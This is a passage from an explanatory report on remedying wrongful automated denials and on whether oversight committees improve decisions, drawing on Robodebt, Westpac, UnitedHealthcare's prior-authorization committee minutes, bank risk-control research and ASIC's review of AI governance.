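Staff should identify affected people by tracing the fault rather than relying on complaints. If a data feed failed between March 3 and April 20, they list everyone whose case used it during that period, including people who withdrew, moved away or died. Suppose the fault caused 1,000 wrongful denials and people appealed 18% of them, the rate for nursing facility denials in the June 2024 data. An organisation that corrected only the appealed cases would miss the other 820.

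It should then reopen those cases without waiting for claims, because people who didn't understand the first letter are unlikely to fill in a form about it. National Australia Bank did something similar for 65,999 current and former staff whom it had underpaid over 14 years. Sözcü's *14 yıl boyunca maaşları eksik yatıran dev banka 66 bin çalışanına rekor*, a Turkish news report, puts the total at A$169 million, including A$34 million in interest. Money for people the bank can't find goes into a government account for unclaimed funds, where they can look for it later. These were payroll errors, but the same method would work for benefits.

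Claim forms make more sense when the organisation doesn't know what each person lost. People who may be entitled to compensation for breaches of Canadian government online accounts in 2020 have until February 2027 to claim online, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement by the Government of Canada on the notice of settlement approval* (2026). An agency that wrongly refused a benefit, however, already has most of the facts it needs to calculate the basic payment.

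Checking every old file can cost more than paying everyone who may have been affected. If 10,000 people may each have lost about $40 and a review costs $60 per file, the reviews alone would cost $600,000, while paying everyone without a review would cost about $400,000.

Paying only the missing benefit may not cover a claimant's losses. Suppose an agency wrongly withholds $1,200, and the claimant pays $150 in late rent fees and $400 in interest on an emergency loan. She is still $550 worse off after she receives the $1,200. The agency could pay interest and a standard sum to everyone affected, and let people with larger losses ask for more. An insurer that wrongly denied care should repay patients who bought it themselves and offer it to those who went without, if it would still help. A lender can invite people to reapply, but it can't easily restore a house purchase that fell through.

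The organisation also has to correct the records it sent elsewhere. A false debt may have reached a collector, a credit bureau or the tax office, so staff need a log of who received it and confirmation that each recipient has changed its records. They should also correct the organisation's own training data, or the next model may learn from the wrongful denials.

### Why organisations resist, and what courts have ordered

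Correcting every affected case costs far more than correcting only the cases of people who complain, and the money may come from the budget of the manager who has to propose it. Lawyers may also worry that contacting people who never complained will look like an admission of liability and lead to more claims. Reopening old cases can take staff away from current ones, but hiring extra people is a better response to that than leaving the errors in place.

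Robodebt shows how far this resistance can go. In 2019 a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in court, and Human Services recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling on averaging. After the Solicitor-General gave advice that September, Renée Leon, who had succeeded Campbell as head of the department in 2017, proposed an apology. According to Leon, the minister, Stuart Robert, replied that the government would "double down". The Commission thought he probably used those words, but meant that the government would find other ways to recover debts without admitting error, not that it would reject the advice.

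Organisations can correct decisions without conceding liability. The Canadian government's settlement is expressly not an admission of wrongdoing, and Earnest denied the allegations when it settled with Massachusetts. While a correction is delayed, interest accumulates and records disappear. In Robodebt's case, the department also continued to raise debts that it later had to refund.

Courts can make neglecting a fault cost more than correcting it. Prihartono (2026), in *ASIC Watch*, reports that because of a fault in an online process at Westpac, an Australian bank, 229 customers who asked for relief from loan repayments got late replies or none. Some were ill or had lost their jobs, and some ended up with bad credit records or had their debts sold to collectors. Westpac spent A$1.7 million, about A$7,400 per customer, on interest refunds, debt waivers and compensation that covered non-financial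 loss. The bank argued that a penalty of A$10 million was enough, but Australia's Federal Court ordered A$26 million, about 15 times what Westpac had spent on customers.

A penalty doesn't return money to the people who lost it, so regulators also need to require repayment. National Australia Bank reported its own payroll problem in 2019 and made repayments under a binding undertaking to the workplace regulator.

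Several recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) would make it harder to ignore warnings like those about averaging. It recommends that the benefits agency not start or continue collecting a disputed debt unless a law expressly allows it. Officials should either finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they didn't, and significant tribunal rulings should go to senior officers. In its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March 2026), Chaney, a member of parliament, was still calling for a law with mandatory safeguards and oversight for automated decisions.

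## Whether committee oversight improves decisions

Companies rarely publish what their oversight committees discuss, but the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained minutes from UnitedHealthcare's Utilization Management Program Committee and quoted from them in its 2024 staff report. In the spring of 2021, UnitedHealthcare's committee considered two tools for prior authorization. It heard that denials had risen in tests of one, and approved both, one of them tentatively.

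### Three meetings at UnitedHealthcare

The committee first met in February 2021. Its job was to check that the company's controls on the use of care were "working broadly as is intended" and to decide which services needed prior authorization. Its criteria included the "value" of reviewing requests in advance and whether doing so would make reviewers apply clinical guidelines more consistently.

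In March, members saw a presentation on the HCE Auto Authorization Model, named after the company's Healthcare Economics department. This model, described earlier, approved some requests and held the rest for review.

On April 16, staff introduced a second tool, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization (MAP), which pointed reviewers to evidence in the patient's file. According to the minutes, MAP was "never a valid source to justify approval or denial of a case". In internal tests, it had shortened the average review by six to ten minutes. Members asked whether the software might introduce bias and were told that the doctor or nurse reviewing the case had to verify that the evidence was acceptable. They approved MAP at the same meeting.

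That answer didn't address the main way such a tool could be biased. Suppose MAP highlights a note that a patient walked 50 feet on Monday but not a note that she fell that night. A nurse who checks the highlighted note will find it genuine. To learn about the fall, the nurse would have to read the rest of the file, and MAP saves time by making that less necessary.

Members also asked in April whether the company had activated the HCE model for Optum, its sister company. It hadn't, but early tests had produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. The minutes describe the increase as "validated" because the new reviews found evidence against coverage that the original reviewers missed.

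In May, some committee members worried about the cost of increasing manual reviews in the Medicare Advantage division. The committee tentatively approved the HCE model and agreed to consider later whether some cases should go to a person instead of being decided automatically.

A UnitedHealthcare spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that the subcommittee's report "mischaracterizes" Medicare Advantage and the company's clinical practices and ignores Medicare criteria requiring closer scrutiny of post-acute care (*UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*). The subcommittee accepts that clinicians still made the denials. The company's explanation for the test results is also plausible. If reviewers had been overlooking evidence, a process that helped them find it would increase denials, and the additional ones would be correct.

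### Why the minutes don't settle the cause

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, but the minutes don't show that either tool was responsible. The HCE model wasn't yet active for Optum in April 2021, and the quoted extracts don't include a launch date or specify which services the tests covered. The company's denial rate across all services barely changed, so a large effect on every kind of care is unlikely, but a model used for only a few services could have had a large effect on those.

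Other things changed at the same time. In March 2021, the agenda of a different internal committee, the Vendor Change Project, included transferring post-acute care for Medicare Advantage patients to naviHealth. Medicare had also relaxed some admission rules during the pandemic, and some insurers had suspended prior authorization for post-acute facilities in parts of the country. Those measures make 2020 and 2021 poor years for a simple before-and-after comparison.

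Denials could also have risen without any reviewer becoming stricter. A model that sends more requests to reviewers produces more denials even if the reviewers refuse the same share of them, as with EviCore's threshold. The concern about manual reviews in May fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it. Only a careful rereading of the additional denials could show whether they were correct.

The claim that staff had validated the increase needs the same scrutiny. If staff looked only for evidence against coverage, they would have found support for the new denials but missed any evidence in the patients' favour. A fair test would also count the denials that became approvals.

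The extracts contain an exact figure for the time MAP saved but none for the rise in denials under the HCE model. They don't record anyone asking:

- how many requests the test included, and how far the denial rate rose;
- who reread the extra denials, and whether they already knew the decision;
- how many of the refused patients met Medicare's criteria;
- how many appealed, and how many won;
- what increase in denials would make the committee withdraw its approval, and on what date it would check.

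Committee members may have asked some of these questions, since minutes are summaries and the subcommittee chose which parts to quote. But the committee heard about the rise in denials before it voted, and a few clinicians could have answered most of the questions by rereading a sample of files.

### Risk controls and losses at banks

The best statistical evidence on this kind of oversight comes from banking. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They collected details of each company's risk management from its public filings between 1994 and 2009 and combined six measures into a single index:

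| Chief risk officer | Board's risk committee |
|---|---|
| Whether the bank has one | Whether an independent member has banking or finance experience |
| Whether that person is an executive officer | Whether it meets more often than the average bank's committee |
| Whether that person is among the five highest-paid executives | |
| How that person's pay compares with the chief executive's | |

The measures were meant to capture how much power a risk officer had, as well as whether there was one. A risk officer who earns far less than the chief executive and isn't an executive officer will find it harder to stop a profitable trade.

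Ellul and Yerramilli then compared the index with each bank's "tail risk" in the following year, defined as the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days. Tail risk averaged 4.7% across the sample. A one-standard-deviation rise in the index was associated with tail risk that was 5.4% lower in their simplest comparison, and 13.2% lower when they compared each bank with itself over time. For a bank with average tail risk, these differences are equivalent to a drop from 4.7% to about 4.4% or 4.1%.

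Banks with stronger controls in 2005 and 2006 also did better in the financial crisis. In 2007 and 2008 they had fewer bad loans, higher profits and tail risk about 10.6% lower for each standard deviation increase in the index. Banks with stronger controls also seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but this relationship was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for the very largest banks holding disproportionately more of them.

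The study doesn't prove that the controls caused the lower losses, because a bank that becomes more cautious may strengthen its risk staff and sell risky assets in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further statistical tests and concluded that changing attitudes to risk couldn't explain the whole result, but they also wrote that the effects of those attitudes and of the controls are very difficult to tell apart.

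Four of the six measures concern the chief risk officer, so the index is at least as much evidence for a powerful executive as for a committee. In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2021), which looks at committees on their own, Stulz and colleagues found that setting up a board risk committee didn't reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that this isn't a failure, because a good committee helps a bank take the amount of risk it has chosen, which may not be less than before.

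The larger problem for this report is that both studies measure losses to the bank. A bank's share price falls when it makes bad loans but hardly reacts when it turns away reliable borrowers. A committee could therefore reduce tail risk by refusing more people, including many who would have repaid. This research gives some reason to think that strong internal oversight can restrain wrongful approvals, but it provides no direct evidence about wrongful denials, which could rise as wrongful approvals fall.

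### Hospital surveys

Hospitals that use predictive models face a choice like an insurer's, since they can rely on the supplier's figures or test the model on their own patients. National surveys suggest that local testing is becoming more common. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports these figures for hospitals that used machine learning:

| Check | 2023 | 2024 |
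|---|---|---|
| Evaluated accuracy for all or most models | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Evaluated bias for all or most models | 45% | 56.9% |
| Evaluated and monitored models after launch | Not reported | 58.1% |

In 2024, about three in ten of these hospitals hadn't checked most of their models for accuracy, and more than four in ten hadn't checked most of them for bias.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes survey questions about the share of a hospital's predictive AI that had been evaluated on local data for accuracy and bias, and monitored after launch. A hospital can report that it evaluated a model even if the results were poor and it changed nothing, so the answers don't measure whether it withdrew a model or whether patients received better care. The figures also aren't broken down by whether the hospital had an oversight committee.

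AI use has since grown quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% of 2,203 hospitals used AI in 2025 and 77% used generative AI, more than double the 2024 share. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 74% had models from their electronic health record vendor. Local testing is more important for these models because the hospitals didn't build them. In the same survey, 30% of hospitals used AI to write prior authorization requests. An insurer's model may therefore be evaluating AI-generated text, and a validation based on requests from 2023 may no longer apply.

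### The Australian review

For *Beware the gap* (2024), the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial services and consumer credit, collected documents from 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms. The documents covered 624 uses of AI that affected consumers or would once deployed. ASIC met 12 of the firms in June 2024.

Seven of the 23 firms had a committee or council to oversee AI or were setting one up. The better committees included executives from different parts of the business and had clear authority over how the firm used AI. Others met infrequently and had poorly defined responsibilities. Some boards received regular reports on AI risk as a whole, while others received occasional reports on part of it or no reports at all.

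ASIC also compared each firm's governance with how much it used AI:

| AI use | Governance | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | Mature | 8 |
| Limited | Little specific to AI | 9 |
| Limited | Mature | 4 |
| Significant | Weak | 2 |

ASIC found that the most mature firms generally had a committee, but this is weak evidence that committees lead to better governance, because ASIC counted having one as a sign of maturity. It also didn't test the outcomes of individual AI uses, so it couldn't compare how often firms with and without committees made wrong decisions.

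One case shows that committee oversight can help but may come late. A firm used a model from an outside platform to predict whether credit applicants would default, and the score could lead to a refusal or a smaller loan. About ten months after deployment, a senior committee received an internal report that called the model a "black box" and said nobody could explain its variables or their effect on an applicant's score. Important documentation was missing, and the firm could monitor the model only to a limited extent. The firm kept using the model for several more months before replacing it with a simpler one that staff could explain.

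The internal review apparently led to a better system, although ASIC doesn't report whether the firm had wrongly refused any applicants or whether it reopened old cases. If the firm scored 1,000 applications a month, about 10,000 people would have received a score before the committee saw the report. A committee that had to approve the model before launch could have asked for the same documents before the firm scored any applicants.

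Another comparison suggests that routine testing and monitoring matter more than the name of the body responsible for them. ASIC describes two firms whose models for predicting default began to produce different scores. At the first, an outside supplier had recalibrated the scores, and staff recorded that "time did not allow for thorough testing". The second noticed the unexpected scores in its weekly monitoring, traced the cause and found that no customers had been affected. ASIC doesn't report whether either firm had an AI committee.

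The regulator found that 14 firms planned to use more AI in the following year. Thirteen were planning to improve their governance or had started to, but only one appeared to have finished before expanding its use of AI. These figures describe firms at the end of 2023, before the fastest growth in generative AI, and many of the firms have probably set up committees since.

### What a direct test would require

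A test of whether a committee improves decisions would compare decisions made with and without it. Since January 2024, US rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers that use prior authorization to have a utilization management committee. Many already had a similar body they could adapt, so the requirement does not provide a clear before-and-after comparison.

The insurers' results also varied widely after the requirement took effect. Two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations pointed out that UnitedHealthcare denied 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation in June 2024, while 16 smaller insurers denied an average of 41%. All of them should have had a committee by then. Their patients may have differed, and neither rate measures how many denials were wrong, but the requirement alone doesn't make insurers apply similar standards.

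An insurer could run its own experiment. It could choose half of its service lines at random, put their models and review procedures under a committee with a veto, and add the other half a year later. Clinicians would then reread random denials from both halves without knowing which was which. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrongful denials from p₁ to p₂, the insurer needs roughly this many cases in each half:

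n = (1.96 + 0.84)²[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 10% to 7% would take about 1,350 denials in each half. If two clinicians each spent 20 minutes on every case, the test would take about 1,800 hours of clinician time. In practice it would need more cases, because errors within a service line often share a cause. It would also need enough service lines that one unusual line couldn't decide the result. The cost would be small for a large insurer, but nobody appears to have published such a test for coverage, credit or benefit decisions.

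### Committees that change nothing

Critics of committees can argue that organisations create them to satisfy regulators while executives keep making the real decisions. Ellul and Yerramilli treated this as the main rival to their own theory. To please supervisors, banks might appoint risk managers "without giving them any real powers". Their figures give this some support. In 1994, 40% of the banks in the sample had a chief risk officer, and by 2008 all of them did, but the financial crisis still caused enormous losses. Banks also seem to have learned little from earlier trouble, since those hit hardest in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 didn't strengthen their controls any more than other banks did.

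A committee also can't easily overcome an organisation's need for savings. CVS considered requiring prior authorization for fewer services but "de-prioritized" the plan because the lost savings were "too large to move forward", according to a presentation for a March 2022 meeting quoted by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. CVS told Fierce Healthcare that many documents in the subcommittee's report were outdated, drafts or material for internal discussion that didn't reflect final decisions. An oversight committee asking for fewer reviews would still have had to justify the lost savings.

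The best reply to the objection is that weak and strong committees behave differently in ways outsiders can measure. The bank index measured rank, pay, experience and how often a committee met, and banks that scored higher did better than others even though nearly all of them had risk staff by then. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a record of how often a committee refused proposals and how often executives overruled it. This only partly answers the objection, because a committee could refuse a few minor proposals each year to look independent, and none of the surveys included such figures. Until someone collects them, the existence of a committee is weak evidence that an organisation's decisions are safe.

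### Responsibility that nobody holds

UnitedHealthcare's discussion of bias in April 2021 shows how a committee can leave nobody responsible. Members raised the concern, but it was left to individual reviewers. A reviewer sees one file at a time, so she can't detect that a tool is highlighting the wrong evidence in thousands of them, and she could reasonably assume that the committee had checked. The transfer to naviHealth went through another committee, so the company also needed someone to track the combined effect on patients.

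But responsibility can also get lost without a committee. ASIC found that many firms left AI to separate business units. These firms usually had an owner for each model but didn't always have a senior executive responsible for AI overall. Some had several registers of models, and one discovered, while answering ASIC, that its register was missing models. A committee can help by keeping a single register and recording who must act on each concern. In the April case, the committee could have asked a named person to test what MAP left out and report back in June. Instead, members accepted an answer that nobody had to follow up, a mistake one executive could have made just as easily.

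### Useful tools that arrive late

Committees also delay good software. If MAP saves six to ten minutes per review and an insurer reviews 10,000 requests a month, reviewers spend an extra 1,000 to 1,700 hours for each month of delay. Patients wait longer for answers, some while occupying hospital beds.

A committee can weigh the delay from a review against the harm the review might prevent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tool has a hidden fault that would add 100 wrongful denials a month and go unnoticed for a year. Launching without a review would cause an expected 120 wrongful denials. If a month-long review always found the fault, it would be worthwhile as long as avoiding one wrongful denial was worth more than 8 to 14 hours of a reviewer's time. If the review found the fault only half of the time, that threshold would rise to 17 to 28 hours. Losing a needed place in a nursing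 facility is almost certainly worse than losing that much reviewer time, though this comparison leaves out the effects of slower decisions on other patients.

Software that can do little harm could be approved in a day. Examples are a tool that only fills in the hospital's address, or one that approves urgent treatment if staff can easily reverse its mistakes. Committees aren't always slow. UnitedHealthcare's committee approved MAP at the meeting where staff introduced it, and tentatively approved the HCE model two months after first seeing it. In this case, a few more weeks to examine the additional denials might have been more useful than a quick vote.

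### Directors who don't know the subject

Many directors lack the knowledge to challenge technical staff. In about 69% of the yearly observations in the bank study, the risk committee had no independent director with experience in finance. Directors with experience of machine learning are likely to be even rarer. A board that can't tell a good validation from a bad one may approve whatever management recommends, and its approval may make the system look safer than it is.

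Adding one expert to the board is of limited help. Her colleagues may defer to her on everything technical, and a knowledge of statistics doesn't qualify her to judge whether a stroke patient needs inpatient rehabilitation. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with more experienced independent directors tended to have weaker internal risk controls, as if the directors' experience replaced the controls. This could mean that knowledgeable directors need fewer controls, or that boards with experts become complacent about them.

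The objection is much stronger against a board that tries to evaluate models itself than against one that checks who evaluated them. Directors can ask how many of the extra denials were wrong without understanding how the HCE model's weights were set. They need independent people to answer that question, and enough confidence to leave a system switched off if those people don't know. An oversight committee of specialists can provide the independent people but can't give directors that confidence.

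### Alternatives to a committee

The UnitedHealthcare case is a convenient way to compare other safeguards, because each can be applied to the same facts:

| Safeguard | What it might have changed in 2021 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A named accountable executive | One person would have had to explain the rise in denials | She may gain from the savings |
| Outside audit | Independent doctors could have reread the extra denials | It usually comes after the harm |
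| Public reporting by service | Outsiders would have seen post-acute denials rise | A denial rate doesn't show which denials were wrong |
| Stronger appeal rights | More patients would have recovered their coverage | Very ill people may still not appeal |
| A ban on automated denial | Probably nothing, since clinicians made the denials | A nominal review is enough to comply |

**A named executive** has the best support from the banking research, because most of the index measured the chief risk officer's position. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite a study that found lower default rates on mortgages from lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay. Those risk managers were separate from the people who earned bonuses on the loans, but an executive who runs prior authorization and answers for its budget doesn't have that separation.

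**Outside auditors** have an advantage over an internal committee because they don't depend on the organisation for their jobs, but their record in Medicare Advantage is mixed. In 2015, CMS audited insurer contracts and cited 56% of them for clinically inappropriate denials. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations argues that years of such audits failed to stop the problem. CMS expected its 2024 audits to examine plans serving about 88% of enrollees. CVS told Fierce Healthcare that it had received a perfect score on an audit of its compliance with the 2024 coverage rules, and Humana said that a CMS audit of its prior authorization decisions had produced no findings on post-acute care.

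Those results could mean that the insurers were following the rules, that auditors read too few files, or that the rules leave so much to judgment that a wrongful denial is hard to prove. Some criteria, for example, depend on whether a patient "needs" special nursing or has an illness that is "complex enough" for hospital care. An audit is much more informative if auditors publish how many denials doctors reread, how the denials were chosen and how often the doctors disagreed.

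**Public reporting** would have revealed the rise in post-acute denials years before a Senate inquiry did. CMS has collected total approvals and denials from insurers but not figures for each service. It once argued that data at that level "could be overwhelming", which may be true for a patient choosing a plan but not for a regulator looking for unusual changes. CMS also declined to make insurers report which software they used in a decision, because it thought the work would outweigh the benefit. Without that information, outsiders can't connect the rise in denials to a tool.

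Published measures can also distort behaviour. Fierce Healthcare reports that a Humana presentation suggested insurers might have a reason not to reverse denials on appeal, because even a small increase in reversals could hurt a plan's star rating. Others have suggested that star ratings encourage insurers to concede appeals. Both incentives may exist at different stages, and neither has much to do with whether the patient met the criteria. Results from blind re-review would be harder to manipulate than denial or appeal rates, but more expensive to collect.

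**Stronger appeal rights** help people directly, unlike committee minutes. If patients and their providers appealed twice as many nursing facility denials as in June 2024 and won as often, appeals would reverse about 34% of denials instead of 17%. The success rate would probably fall as people with weaker cases appealed, and patients would still lose days of care while they waited. Appeals also correct one decision at a time, so they protect future patients only if someone in the organisation looks for the common cause. That is a job for a committee or an executive with the power to change the system.

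**A ban on automated denial** would have the most effect where software now decides alone. In Michigan, requiring a person to decide would at least have given someone a chance to notice an empty file. UnitedHealthcare already had such a ban as company policy, and denials in the tests rose anyway. In July 2026 two members of the subcommittee asked UnitedHealthcare whether people still made every final denial, and what the company had done since October 2025 to keep predictive software from swaying them.
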